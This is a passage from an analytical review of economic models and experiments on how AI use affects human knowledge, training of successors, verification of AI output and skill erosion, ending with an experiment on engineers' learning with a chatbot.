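| 0 | 0.80 | 0.009 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.026 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.084 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 0 | none | 0 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | none | 0 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | none | 0 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

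With an elasticity of 5, a community that starts above the tipping point settles at the stock shown, and one that starts below it falls to zero. Better AI lowers the stock and raises the tipping point until the two meet, here at an accuracy of about 0.25. Beyond this collapse threshold, no positive stock can last, however much the community knew at the start. The stock drops abruptly at the threshold, from about 0.23 to zero. AI of that accuracy raises a person's chance of judging their own case correctly only from 68% to 74%, so in this example a fairly weak tool is enough to cause collapse.

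With an elasticity of 2, there is no tipping point, and the stock of general knowledge would return to 0.80 if the AI disappeared. But a community in the bottom row of the table has lost more than nine-tenths of its general knowledge and will not recover it while the AI remains in use. The model still predicts that better AI reduces general knowledge when the elasticity is below 4.

### The best accuracy and how to keep to it

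More accurate AI has a direct benefit, because people judge their own cases better, and an indirect cost, because they learn less and leave less general knowledge behind. The benefit shrinks as advice becomes nearly perfect. The cost grows as the stock runs down, since each further loss does more damage when little is left. Under a mild condition on what people know about their own cases beforehand, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that welfare rises up to some level of accuracy and falls after it. In the example with an elasticity of 2, the best accuracy is about 0.45. With an elasticity of 5 it is zero, so in the long run any AI at all makes people worse off. (The theorem allows for this, although summaries of the paper tend to mention only the "sweet spot" in the middle.)

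Better pooling of human knowledge always helps in this model. A larger *I* makes the same effort more informative, and the larger stock of knowledge gives people a reason to learn more. A larger *I* also raises the collapse threshold, but only logarithmically. In the elasticity-5 example, making the community ten times larger raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.80, and another tenfold increase raises it to about 1.4. For very large communities, the threshold grows like $2(\alpha-1)\log I$ and the best accuracy grows like $2(\alpha-1)/\alpha$ times $\log I$. The ratio of the best accuracy to the threshold therefore tends to $1/\alpha$.

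At $\alpha=1.2$ that ratio is 0.83, which would put the best accuracy well below the collapse threshold. A regulator could not rely on this gap as a safety margin, because the formula describes a limit and the example is still far from it with 39,000 people, where the ratio is zero. At $\alpha=1.5$ the ratio is meaningless because there is no collapse threshold.

If a community is already below its tipping point, a cap on AI accuracy comes too late. The paper therefore proposes a two-phase policy. A regulator first suspends all AI advice so that people have to learn for themselves, then allows AI back once the stock of knowledge is high enough, with its accuracy capped at the best level. If the stock in the elasticity-5 community has fallen to 0.05 and the regulator wants to permit an accuracy of 0.2, the suspension has to last about eight periods to lift the stock past 0.084. Each period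 brings a new group of people who have to manage without AI. The paper proves that this policy is optimal for average welfare over an infinite future, a measure that gives no weight to anyone who lives through the suspension.

In the most detailed published critique, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) argue that a cap on AI accuracy is politically infeasible. They argue that no developer wants to degrade its own product, that a country leading in AI has little reason to agree to a limit, and that accuracy has too many dimensions for an inspector to verify easily. They allow that individual professions could impose limits, as several already do on how their members give advice. The model does not address this objection because it leaves out developers and governments. The objection weakens the case for the cap but does not challenge the model's account of how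 knowledge collapses.

There are milder ways to keep people learning. The economist Dani Rodrik suggests that researchers disclose how they used AI and that journals and employers give more weight to human work. These measures would reward people for effort even as AI advice improves. Rodrik shares the worry about collapse but calls it "only a theoretical possibility for now". The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of the model, similarly predicts that in professions with mandatory training, AI will erode knowledge but not eliminate it.

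### When an AI does the pooling

Kallel and El Louadi prefer better pooling to a cap because a country or profession can organise pooling on its own. In the model, pooling can't go wrong because the community gives every contribution its proper weight. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, examines what happens when an AI assigns the weights.

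Everyone in the companion model starts with one noisy but unbiased piece of information. They then repeatedly replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of the people they listen to, which economists call DeGroot learning. An AI trains on these beliefs, and people also give its output some weight. Nobody chooses how hard to learn and no new information arrives, so any harm comes only from how beliefs are pooled.

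People can pool information badly even without AI. If a majority group is three times the size of a minority, and people are ten times more likely to be connected to someone in their own group than to someone in the other, the majority holds 75% of the information but has about 88% of the influence on what everyone eventually believes. If an AI is retrained quickly, it learns from these skewed beliefs and feeds them back. When retraining is slow enough, some choices of training weights reliably improve on having no AI, but the main theorem identifies a speed beyond which essentially none do.

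"Reliably" is a demanding standard here because the same weights have to help at every level of reliance in both groups and across a range of networks. For groups of these sizes, that range must include networks where people are more than sixty times as likely to connect within their group as outside it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a typical fast-retraining AI makes beliefs less accurate. In this example, though, the AI always makes beliefs less accurate if more than 90% of the training weight goes to the majority. Tilting the weights towards the minority isn't a dependable fix, because it helps only at intermediate levels of segregation, at least when people rely on the AI only a little.

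The companion paper also compares one global AI with several specialised ones, each trained on the group that has first-hand information about its topic. On every topic, the specialised systems do better than having no AI, and replacing them with a single global system worsens the outcome on at least one topic. Although this result depends on somebody knowing which group is well informed, it qualifies the advice to pool more knowledge. A well-kept public forum and a chatbot trained on it both combine what many people know, but a larger *I* in the first model represents only pooling that weights this knowledge correctly.

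### Other sources of general knowledge

The baseline model assumes that AI contributes nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi call this the model's most vulnerable assumption and cite the protein structures that AlphaFold predicted, which any biologist can use. They add that AI may help people share what they learn, for instance by turning a difficult case into a publishable report. Both are good points against the baseline model, but Acemoglu and colleagues consider each in an extension.

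In the first extension, more accurate AI also improves pooling, so *I* grows from its original size in proportion to $e^{\eta\tau_A}$. General knowledge still tends to zero as accuracy increases without limit, provided that $\eta$ is below $1/[2(\alpha-1)]$. At $\alpha=1.2$, the proof holds unless each extra unit of accuracy multiplies the community's pooling about twelvefold. At $\alpha=1.5$, the threshold is a factor of about 2.7. Kallel and El Louadi's case report example fits the same extension because it raises $\lambda_G$, the general knowledge that a unit of effort yields, and doubling $\lambda_G$ has the same effect in the equations as doubling *I*.

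In the second extension, AI adds a fixed amount of new general knowledge each period, so zero is no longer a steady state. The elasticity-5 community with an AI accuracy of 0.3 collapsed in the table. Before AI, its members together added 3.2 units of precision per period. If AI adds just 0.01, about 0.3% of that, the stock settles at about 0.19 instead of zero. If AI adds 0.5, the stock can't settle below 0.5 even if people stop learning altogether. Even a small contribution from AI therefore overturns the prediction of complete collapse, although a fall from 0.80 to 0.19 would still be a disaster.

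In this extension, machines add the same amount of knowledge however accurate the AI becomes. Kallel and El Louadi let that amount grow with accuracy, which seems more realistic if the same progress drives both. General knowledge can then rise as AI improves. Whether it rises or falls depends on which of the two grows faster, and this probably differs between fields. According to the original paper, machines are likely to add real knowledge where something can check their output mechanically, as in games and formal proofs, and to recycle their own errors where checking is slow or expensive. If so, the model is most worrying in the fields where verification is hardest.

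In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins suggests that older experts could be a human source of shared knowledge. Everyone in the model belongs to a group of identical people who learn for their own benefit and then leave, but real communities also have older experts who teach and maintain standards. They do this because they care about their successors and their reputations, so better AI advice doesn't remove their motive. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, since some anthropologists think humans evolved long lives because grandmothers provided for their descendants. Robbins correctly points out that the experts' contribution enters the equations in the same way as machine-made knowledge, and that even a small amount keeps the stock of shared knowledge above zero.

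But older experts retire, and if beginners stop learning when AI arrives, no experts will be left after one working lifetime, unless some beginners learn for other reasons. Treating the older experts' contribution as constant ignores this loss, which is the hardest part of the problem. Overlapping generations would slow the decline in the model and might hide it, because the community would still look well informed while its experts aged.

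Total collapse also depends on the assumption that knowing about a personal case is worthless without general knowledge, which these critics mostly pass over. A patient who takes the right pill benefits without understanding the disease. Suppose a tenth of the value of a good decision comes from getting the personal judgement right, whatever the person knows in general. People then have some reason to study their own cases even when general knowledge is zero, and their studying produces a little general knowledge, so zero is no longer a steady state. In the elasticity-5 example with an AI accuracy of 0.3, the stock of general knowledge settles at about 0.48 instead of collapsing, though better AI still lowers it.

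The last extension lets the two products of learning respond differently to effort. A person's contribution to general knowledge becomes proportional to $e^\beta$ instead of *e*, which changes the threshold elasticity from 4 to $4/\beta$. With $\beta=0.5$, someone who halves their effort reduces their public contribution by only 29%, and collapse is a stable outcome only above an elasticity of 8. With $\beta=2$, the threshold is 2. The paper describes this extension as letting people choose the direction of their learning, but they still choose only how much to learn, and $\beta$ is the same for everyone.

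None of the extensions addresses Kallel and El Louadi's complaint that the model's two categories of knowledge never change. Kallel and El Louadi, who attribute this point to early commentaries by the economists Carlo Cordasco and Sebastian Galiani, argue that AI may create new skills, such as judging and directing machines, while making old ones obsolete. If so, a model that includes only the losses will overstate the harm. The model does leave out new skills, but this would be an objection to its conclusion only if someone showed that they make up for the old ones, which Kallel and El Louadi call an open question.

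### An elasticity that nobody has measured

Much depends on whether the elasticity is above 4, but Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate it. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the most important gap and expect the elasticity to vary. Doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect, and probably won't abandon their training because a machine answers well. People who learn only to get a task done may quickly stop learning. An elasticity above 4 means cutting effort by more than 94% when the reward halves, which seems extreme for a regulated profession but conceivable for a hobbyist who wants a working script.

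They propose comparing teams or firms that adopt AI assistants at different times, and tracking public contributions such as documentation and shared solutions. They also list three difficulties. People may keep reasoning but do so in private channels, which is one reason falling activity on Stack Overflow is hard to interpret. Short studies may miss slow changes in professional norms. Contributions to a public site are only one part of learning effort.

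Another problem with the proposal is that Kallel and El Louadi define elasticity as the response of effort to the accuracy of AI, whereas the threshold of 4 applies to the response of effort to its reward. The relation between the two depends on how accurate the AI already is. In the worked example, someone exactly at the threshold would have an elasticity, by Kallel and El Louadi's definition, of about 1.1 when the AI's accuracy is 0.3 and 3 when it is 1. A study that used their definition would also have to measure the AI's accuracy on the same scale before its results could be compared with the threshold.

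Kallel and El Louadi also recall that people have feared for human memory and thought since Socrates complained about writing, and that the fears mostly proved wrong. They concede that AI may differ, because it can replace reasoning itself and not just the storage of results. The history is a reason to start out sceptical of such fears, but we can't estimate the elasticity from it.

### Does the AI get worse as people know less?

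Many accounts of the model describe a loop in which people stop learning, general knowledge declines, and the AI that relies on it declines too. Rodrik warns of "destroying the knowledge base on which AI itself relies". The original paper's introduction also states that community knowledge is an input to AI.

In the original equations, the AI's accuracy, $\tau_A$, is a constant that doesn't depend on general knowledge. Even when general knowledge reaches zero, the AI describes each person's case as accurately as before. Its advice becomes useless only because the model assigns no value to personal knowledge on its own. Kallel and El Louadi draw a link from general knowledge to AI accuracy in a diagram and call declining AI advice the model's "most distinctive" prediction, but their own simplified equations also take accuracy as given. Evidence that AI advice kept improving in fields where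 people had stopped sharing knowledge would therefore count against the popular version of the theory but not the original.

Complete collapse would probably be less likely if AI advice in the model deteriorated as general knowledge declined, because learning for oneself would become more worthwhile again and people would put in more effort. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) models a similar feedback loop, in which the mix of human and AI-made data determines how productive AI is. AI displaces workers at first, but the displacement partly reverses as the data gets worse. This correction works only if people notice that the advice has become less reliable, and in all these models they know exactly how accurate their AI is.

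### What a stock of knowledge leaves out

*X* represents general knowledge rather than verification capacity, although a community shares both and individual learning sustains both. The model still supports part of the argument about verification, because it shows that people can deplete something they all need while each of them gets better advice. If people need general knowledge to recognise a bad answer, a falling *X* also means that they catch fewer errors.

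Nobody in the model checks anything. The public signals are noisy but unbiased, the community combines them perfectly, and knowledge declines only because the world changes. A false claim can't enter the stock of knowledge and stay there, as the rounding fault did on Stack Overflow for nine years. People also give the AI's advice the weight it deserves, so there is no automation bias. And because everyone lives for a single period, nobody can build or lose skills over a career. The model therefore can't be used to distinguish deskilling from never-skilling, or to estimate how long either would take to repair.

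Like Meng's model, this one treats the shared good as a summation good, meaning the total is the sum of everyone's contributions. This assumption fits knowledge built up from many small observations, such as how patients respond to a drug, better than it fits errors that one expert can correct for everyone.

Fetzer's *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop* addresses verification more directly. Fetzer accepts the model's mechanism but argues that the danger is greater than the model implies, because financial markets already reward predictions about individuals far more than they reward validation and replication. Fetzer proposes public institutions that fund verification and keep claims open to audit, and presents this as raising *I*, the community's capacity to pool knowledge in the model. But this would add a new element to the model, since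 contributions in it need no validation. Fetzer does not measure how strong the financial incentives are.

Work on social learning has begun to model the missing step. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of a population whose members can learn for themselves or copy from an AI that tracks the population's average. They start from Rogers' paradox, the finding that easy copying need not make a population better off, because copiers benefit from people who keep up with a changing world but leave fewer people doing so. The paradox persists when AI is added, but disappears when people who copy an answer and see it fail can then learn for themselves. This requires them to notice the failure and still be able to learn without the AI.

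## Models of training successors, paying for checks and recovering lost skill

To recover from an AI's mistakes, people need teachers, someone willing to pay for checking, and enough time to regain neglected skills. The knowledge-collapse model omits all three. More recent models each include one of them, and in each the market may supply too little skill for a different reason.

### Entry-level work as payment for training

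*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models firms that automate the tasks they used to give to novices. An expert can't produce anything until either novices or machines do the routine tasks. Novices also pick up tacit knowledge as they work. This is know-how that nobody can fully write down, such as the judgement to spot an anomaly that a standard procedure would miss. In the model, a novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for, and then takes on novices of their own.

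Suppose each working expert needs *n* novices. Each generation has as many novices as experts, so only the best $1/n$ of the experts get any, and the next generation consists entirely of copies of them. With $n=1.7$, the value in Ide's illustration, the top 59% of experts train everybody. In the long run, output grows each period by the factor

$$1+g=n^{\theta}$$

where $\theta$ measures how far the best experts are ahead of the rest. With $\theta=0.5$, one expert in four is at least twice as good as the weakest.

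Now let machines take over $\Delta$ of the novices' tasks. After *t* periods, output compared with what it would otherwise have been is

$$\frac{\tilde Y_t}{Y_t}=\left(\frac{m}{h}\right)^{\Delta}\left(1-\frac{\Delta}{n}\right)^{-(1-\theta)}\left(1-\frac{\Delta}{n}\right)^{\theta t}$$

where *m* and *h* are the productivity of machines and novices. The first factor is the gain from using better tools. The second is also a gain, because the leading experts now need fewer novices, which allows weaker experts to hire some and start producing. The third factor starts at 1 and shrinks every period, because novices who would have learned from a leading expert now learn from a weaker one.

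In Ide's illustration, machines are twice as productive as novices and take over half a unit of the tasks. The top 83% of experts now do the teaching, instead of the top 59%, so teachers are worse on average. Output jumps by 68%, but after three periods it falls back to where it would have been without the machines, and after five it is 30% lower. (The discount factor suggests periods of ten years.) Nobody loses a job or goes without training in this example, so it involves neither deskilling nor never-skilling.

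Experts working when automation arrives gain from it. Before subtracting the cost of the machines, lifetime income also rises by 68% for the worst-placed novices of the first generation. Most of the people who lose have not started work yet, so it is hard to see who would object at the time.

The August 2025 version of the paper gave rough estimates of the loss. Automating 5% of entry-level tasks would reduce annual growth in US output per person by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% would reduce it by about 0.35. With 30% automated, output would be about 7% higher after ten years but nearly 20% lower after a century. Ide described these estimates as neither a calibration nor a forecast, and left out any new junior jobs or AI-assisted innovation. The main text of the June 2026 version no longer gives such figures. They are best read as an illustration of how a small change in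 growth adds up over time.

### Why novices can't pay to keep their places

A training place with a leading expert is worth much more to a novice than the wage. In the model, novices pay for the place by accepting lower wages, but a wage can't fall below zero. Novices also have no savings, and nobody will lend to them because a lender can't verify or repossess tacit knowledge. Applicants therefore can't outbid one another once the wage reaches zero, so the best experts have more applicants than places.

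Suppose an expert would earn an extra 10 by replacing a novice with a machine, and the novice would later earn an extra 30 by keeping the training place. A novice who could borrow would offer the expert 11 to stay, and both would be better off. But if the novice cannot borrow and already works for nothing, they have nothing more to offer, so the expert buys the machine.

Ide proves that automation can reduce total welfare in this way if people care enough about the future. The result can be quite sensitive to how much they care. With the values in the illustration and machines that cost almost nothing, automation reduces welfare if people discount the future by 4% a year but increases it at 5%.

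The market fails because novices cannot borrow to pay for their training. Without the floor on wages, experts could charge for the full value of the skill they pass on, including what their novices would later charge novices of their own. This differs from free riding on a public good, because an expert can easily exclude a novice from training. Ide's model does not include the further benefit to strangers who rely on skilled checkers.

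Counting entry-level jobs isn't enough to guide policy, because the number of jobs can stay the same while the training they provide gets worse. Ide suggests taxing or limiting some uses of entry-level automation, subsidising junior posts with good mentors, and supporting training like medical residencies. A flat subsidy for every junior job would also pay for many posts with weak mentors.

The model's results are less alarming for best-shot goods. The share of people above any fixed standard of skill multiplies by *n* in each generation until it reaches everyone. If one person in 1,000 can find a certain kind of fault, then after five generations about 14 in 1,000 can with $n=1.7$, and 2.5 in 1,000 with $n=1.2$. As long as *n* stays above 1, automation slows the spread of the best skills but doesn't wipe them out. If *n* falls below 1, experts no longer replace themselves. With $n=0.8$,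 only about one person in 3,000 can find the fault after five generations. Some novices then find no expert to learn from, and never-skilling begins.

The slowdown depends on the assumption that an expert can run only one project at a time. Ide relaxes this assumption in an extension where machines save supervision time, so that an expert can take on more projects. If supervision times simply add up, taking on more projects doesn't let the expert train more novices. An expert with time for ten novices has time for ten whether they work on five projects or on ten, and any time spent supervising machines reduces that number. But if machines are much more productive than novices and also make the remaining novices quicker to supervise, leading experts may train more people than before, and growth then speeds up.

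Other changes could also reverse the result. New tasks that only people can do would increase *n*. In the model, automating routine work does no harm if novices learn nothing from it. An AI that taught tacit knowledge well would make learning depend less on having a good mentor. Ide cites early evidence that junior hiring is falling, but acknowledges that this evidence doesn't show where the affected juniors end up, which is what the model is about.

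### When doing gets cheaper faster than checking

Ide's experts see to it that the work is good, and nobody has to decide whether a check is worth its price. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put that decision at the centre. They compare what it costs to automate a task, $c_A$, with what it costs a person to verify the result, $c_H$:

$$c_A=\frac{\mathcal H}{K_C\,(A+K_{IP})},\qquad c_H=w(S)\,\frac{t_{fb}}{S}$$

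$\mathcal H$ is the complexity of the task, $K_C$ is computing power, and *A* and $K_{IP}$ are public and proprietary knowledge. Doubling the computing power halves the cost of automating every task. The cost of checking depends instead on how long a mistake takes to become apparent, $t_{fb}$, which is milliseconds for some programming errors and years for a bad investment. Experience, *S*, makes a checker faster but raises the wage, *w*. A checker who works twice as fast for three times the wage costs 50% more per check.

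A firm automates a task when $c_A$ is below the human wage, and people can afford to check it when $c_H$ is below a budget. Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that pass the first test minus the share that pass the second:

$$\Delta m=m_A-m_H$$

Take an economy with ten tasks:

| | Affordable to check | Too costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | 4 | 2 |
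| Costly to automate | 1 | 3 |

Agents can cheaply do six of the ten tasks and people can afford to check five, so the gap is 0.1, or one task in ten. But two of the tasks are cheap to automate and too costly to check. The gap can even be zero while nobody checks any of the automated work, if the tasks agents can do are all ones people can't afford to check. So a gap of zero doesn't show that automated work is being checked, though a positive gap is still a warning.

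A firm can be rational to leave the work unchecked. Suppose a report costs 100 when a person writes it and 5 when an agent does, and that a check costs 60 and catches every mistake. One in 50 agent reports contains a mistake that causes 5,000 in damage, of which the firm bears only 1,000.

| | Cost to the firm | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Human writer, assumed faultless | 100 | 100 |
| Agent with a check | 65 | 65 |
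| Agent without a check | 25 | 105 |

The firm chooses the option that costs it the least, even though that option costs society the most. Catalini and colleagues call the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality, because unchecked work can look exactly like good work until the damage appears.

Skipping a check isn't always a mistake, though. If the total damage were 2,000 instead of 5,000, a check costing 60 would prevent an expected loss of only 40. This case can't arise in the model, where unchecked agent work adds nothing to output even when it is correct. That assumption makes human checking the limit on growth. Without it, a very reliable AI, whose unchecked work would mostly be correct, could keep output growing well past the point where people could check it.

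The formula for the harm has a separate problem. It is

$$X_A=(1-\tau)(1-s_v)L_a$$

where $L_a$ is the amount of agent labour, $\tau$ is how closely the agents follow human intentions, and $s_v$ is the share of all tasks that are both cheap to automate and affordable to check. In the ten-task economy $s_v$ is 0.4, so the formula treats 60% of agent labour as unchecked. But four of the six tasks behind that figure are too costly to automate, and no firm would give them to an agent. If agents spread their work evenly over the six tasks they can do cheaply, a third of it goes unchecked. The formula nearly doubles the harm.

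### Fewer juniors and recorded experts

Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen because agents improve while the supply of experienced checkers shrinks. Experience grows with education, $T_e$, and with hands-on work, $T_m$, and fades at the rate *d*:

$$\dot S=\delta\,T_e^{\gamma}\,(T_m+\sigma T_{sim})^{1-\gamma}-dS$$

$T_{sim}$ is time spent on simulated practice, and $\sigma$ measures how well it substitutes for hands-on work. When firms automate junior work, $T_m$ falls, and fewer people later have the experience to check agents. The paper calls this the "missing junior loop". If $\gamma$ is 0.3 and hands-on work falls by 90%, experience eventually drops to a fifth of its old level, however good the schools are. If people spend the lost hours on simulations that are half as effective as hands-on work, experience drops only to about two-thirds of its old level.

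The novices in Ide's model all get hands-on experience and lose only the better mentors, whereas these juniors lose the experience. If both happened in the same profession, the losses would presumably add up.

The equation also implies that checking teaches the checker nothing, because it doesn't include time spent on verification. In this model, a junior who spends a year finding mistakes in contracts drafted by an AI agent gains no experience. This seems too pessimistic, though a novice may not know enough to find the mistakes. If reviewing AI output trained people as well as writing the first draft did, the problem of the missing junior loop would largely disappear.

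Existing experts face a different problem, the "codifier's curse". When they correct an agent, the firm records the correction and uses it to train the next version, so each hour of expert checking makes it cheaper to automate the expert's own job. Experts can't easily prevent this by refusing. Suppose a field has two experts, a firm offers each of them 50 to record their work, and each recording reduces both experts' future earnings by 30. An expert who sells gains 20, whatever the other does. If both sell, each receives 50 but loses 60, which leaves them worse off than if both had refused.

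Their loss is not necessarily a loss for society, because clients pay less and a recorded correction can help other people to check. Lundblad's article turned one programmer's skill into a test that anyone can run in seconds. In the equations above, recorded knowledge makes automation cheaper but never makes checking cheaper, and this assumption produces much of the widening gap. It may well hold for a record that stays inside one company's training data, but a published explanation with the test case attached does make checking cheaper. Catalini and colleagues also let AI do the checking, at a cost that falls as computing power grows, but they assume that the checking AI shares the agent's blind spots.

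### Liability, shared records and simulated practice

Catalini and colleagues want firms to bear the losses that their AI agents cause. In the report's example, a firm liable for the full 5,000 would face an expected cost of 105 without a check, so it would pay for one. Unlike a rule requiring a human check on everything, liability also lets firms skip checks that aren't worth the cost. But liability works only if the victim can trace the damage to the firm and the firm can pay. Both are least likely where mistakes take years to appear, which is also where checking is most expensive in the model.

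They also want governments to treat verification infrastructure as a public good, including standard incident reports, execution records that auditors can inspect, and "ground truth", meaning reliable data on the right answers. Like a published correction, a published set of confirmed answers is a public good, and it lets experts check more in each hour.

Simulated practice could replace the experience that juniors used to get at work. A trainee auditor could work through hundreds of invented accounts with known frauds in them, including rare frauds that few auditors meet in a career. Fees from junior work used to cover the cost of training, but practice accounts bring in no fees, so somebody has to pay for them. The novices in Ide's model have no money and cannot borrow, and an employer who pays may lose the trained junior to a competitor. If AI makes good simulations very cheap, the remaining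 cost is the trainee's time, which is still considerable in a profession that takes years to learn.

### Why a reliant population doesn't go back

A population that still has teachers and can afford checks may stay reliant on an AI that serves it badly. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who work either alone or with AI. Someone working alone earns a payoff equal to their skill, which practice gradually raises towards 1. Someone working with AI earns a payoff *b*, whatever their skill, while their skill decays towards zero. From time to time, each person compares their payoff with that of a randomly chosen colleague and tends to copy the colleague's way of working if it earns more.

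When everyone is an expert, others copy the first person to try AI only if using it earns more than expert work, so AI spreads when *b* is above 1. Because skill fades, people may not return to working alone as soon as *b* falls below 1 again, as they would if skill lasted. The first person to stop using AI in a fully reliant population starts with no skill and earns almost nothing. Their earnings improve with practice, but they may well go back to AI before they see much improvement.

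Lambiotte proves that working alone spreads if this person's skill, averaged over the time they hold out, is greater than *b*. When earnings have only a weak influence on whom people copy, the average is

$$\theta^*=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\lambda_R/2}=\frac{\rho}{1+\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{2\lambda}{\lambda_R}$$

where $\lambda$ is the speed of relearning and $\lambda_R$ is how often people reconsider. If they reconsider about once a week and skills take about five weeks to adapt, $\lambda/\lambda_R$ is 0.2 and $\rho$ is 0.4. The formula then gives 0.29. In the main version, where earnings matter more, the least skilled give up first. This raises the average skill of those who persist, and the threshold becomes 0.32. If people relearn twice as fast, $\rho$ is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.49.

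The formula does not include how fast skill was lost. A long-reliant person starts from zero whether the skill took a month or ten years to disappear, so the outcome depends on how much comes back before they lose patience. The speed of erosion matters earlier, while some people still work alone. With *b* at 0.6 and relearning at its usual speed, a settled population tips into full reliance once 71% of people use AI if skills erode half as fast as people relearn them, and once 48% do if skills erode twice as fast as people relearn them.

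Between the two thresholds, whichever way of working is already established persists. If *b* is 0.6 and $\rho$ is 0.4, experts ignore AI and earn 1 each, while people who already rely on AI keep using it and earn 0.6 each. The reliant users are mainly hurting themselves, because nobody's earnings depend on what others do in this version. There is still a kind of externality, because someone who perseveres sets an example that others can copy and gets nothing for it.

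The trap depends heavily on people being short-sighted. With weak imitation, a person who gives up AI returns to it after about two weeks on average, but their skill needs about five weeks to recover. Someone who foresaw the recovery would compare *b* with their future earnings from working alone. With a discount rate *r*, they would have a threshold of $\lambda/(\lambda+r)$, which is the same formula with the discount rate in place of the switching rate. At 5% a year, a person who relearns in about five weeks would return to working alone for any *b* below about 0.995, and the trap almost disappears. If relearning takes about five years, the threshold is 0.8. Lambiotte names forward-looking decisions as a natural extension. Lock-in seems most plausible for skills that take years to rebuild, or for people who can't risk a bad month, such as Meng's worker with an output target to meet.

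The result also depends on the assumption that AI benefits everyone equally. If skill multiplied what AI contributes, as in Meng's model, a fully deskilled population would get no benefit from AI, and anyone who relearned even a little would do better without it. Keeping some skill permanently would also help. If trained people never fell below half of an expert's skill, the weak-imitation threshold at $\rho=0.4$ would rise from 0.29 to 0.64.

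### How a temporary price cut can last

Lambiotte next lets people occasionally choose at random, so that there is always someone to imitate. When 2% of decisions are random, both ways of working are stable for *b* between 0.48 and 0.82. The simulations begin with *b* at 0.6 and few people using AI. Then *b* jumps to 1.2, as it might if a company cut its prices sharply to win customers, and later returns to 0.6.

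When the cheap period lasted 15 time units, every simulated population went back to working alone. At 16 units, 30% of the populations stayed with AI, and from 17 units all of them did, at least for the 400 units the simulations continued. If people make decisions weekly, 17 units is about four months. By then most people have switched and their skills have faded, so when the price goes back up, working alone earns them less than using AI.

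The speed of erosion does matter here. The cheap period has to last about 37 units to trap people if skills fade at a quarter of the speed in the main example, but only about 11 if they fade at four times that speed. Tools that keep people practising would therefore lengthen the time it takes to trap them, and retraining would make it easier to stop relying on AI. Economists have long known that firms can profit from switching costs, such as the cost of learning a competitor's software. The switching cost of AI is unusual because it starts close to zero and grows the longer people use it.

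Lambiotte doesn't calibrate the model to data, so the times are only illustrative. If a skill fades over years, a promotion of a few months would do little lasting damage.

### Who still has the skill

Average skill can be a poor guide to whether a population will recover. Lambiotte simulated populations that started with 70% of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6. Some populations went back to working alone and others became fully reliant on AI, depending on who had the skill. A unit of skill had about three times as much influence when it belonged to someone working alone as when it belonged to an AI user. This was because others could see what the person working alone earned from it, while the AI user's skill was hidden and fading.

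This is another problem with Meng's measure of verification capacity, which depends only on average skill. A country whose engineers learned to code before AI, and have not coded unaided since, could score well on it just before losing most of its capacity.

Lambiotte's model closely follows an earlier one. In October 2026, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, described a similar population with one more force at its centre. AI-assisted work becomes less distinctive as more people use the same tools, so it earns less. This crowding works against lock-in. If people switch readily and working alone earns an expert 1, a population can get stuck only if

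$$(1-\eta)-c>8m$$

where $\eta$ is the lowest level to which skill can fall, *c* is the strength of crowding, and *m* is the rate of random switching. In their main example, with $\eta=0$ and $c=0.25$, adoption stays low until the benefit of AI reaches 0.925 and then jumps. It doesn't fall back until the benefit drops to 0.325. (That this is so close to Lambiotte's 0.32 is a coincidence, because Lambiotte's figure involves no crowding and a different speed of relearning.)

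Frigerio and colleagues had already found that lock-in weakens when people stay with one way of working for longer, because those who work alone then become much more skilled than the average. But the population can then split into highly skilled independent workers and people who depend on AI. Lambiotte explains the weaker lock-in by considering the person who holds out, extends the result to stronger imitation, and works out how long a temporary advantage must last. Crowding also weakens lock-in in both models. In Lambiotte's, it raises the threshold for going back by *c* and leaves the threshold for adopting AI at 1, so at $\rho=0.4$ lock-in disappears once *c* exceeds about 0.68.

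In these models, more varied AI output makes reliance harder to reverse, because sameness is one of the few things that drive people back to working alone. People who worry that chatbots make everyone write alike would still welcome more variety. Neither model includes the shared errors that make sameness dangerous in Meng's model.

Lambiotte points out that studies of earlier technologies often measured how much less people learned while using a tool, and more rarely whether they lost skills they already had. The return threshold depends instead on how quickly people improve once the tool is gone. To measure that, researchers would have to test people when they lose access to AI, let them practise without it, and test them again weeks or months later.

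## Experiments on skill after AI use and on catching AI errors

Most experiments on AI and skill carry out only the first part of that test. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI, then take the AI away and test everyone. Other experiments let people keep using an AI that gives some wrong advice, and count how often they notice. Verification capacity depends on both how well people perform without AI and how often they catch its errors.

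### What people can do once the AI is gone

The trial closest to the problem of supervising AI comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested 52 software engineers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and half had a sidebar chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o) that could write both programs on request. All 52 then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and the concepts behind the library.

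Engineers with the chatbot averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect was 0.74 standard deviations, meaning the average engineer without AI scored higher than about three-quarters of those with it. But with only 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 1.3 standard deviations. The chatbot saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

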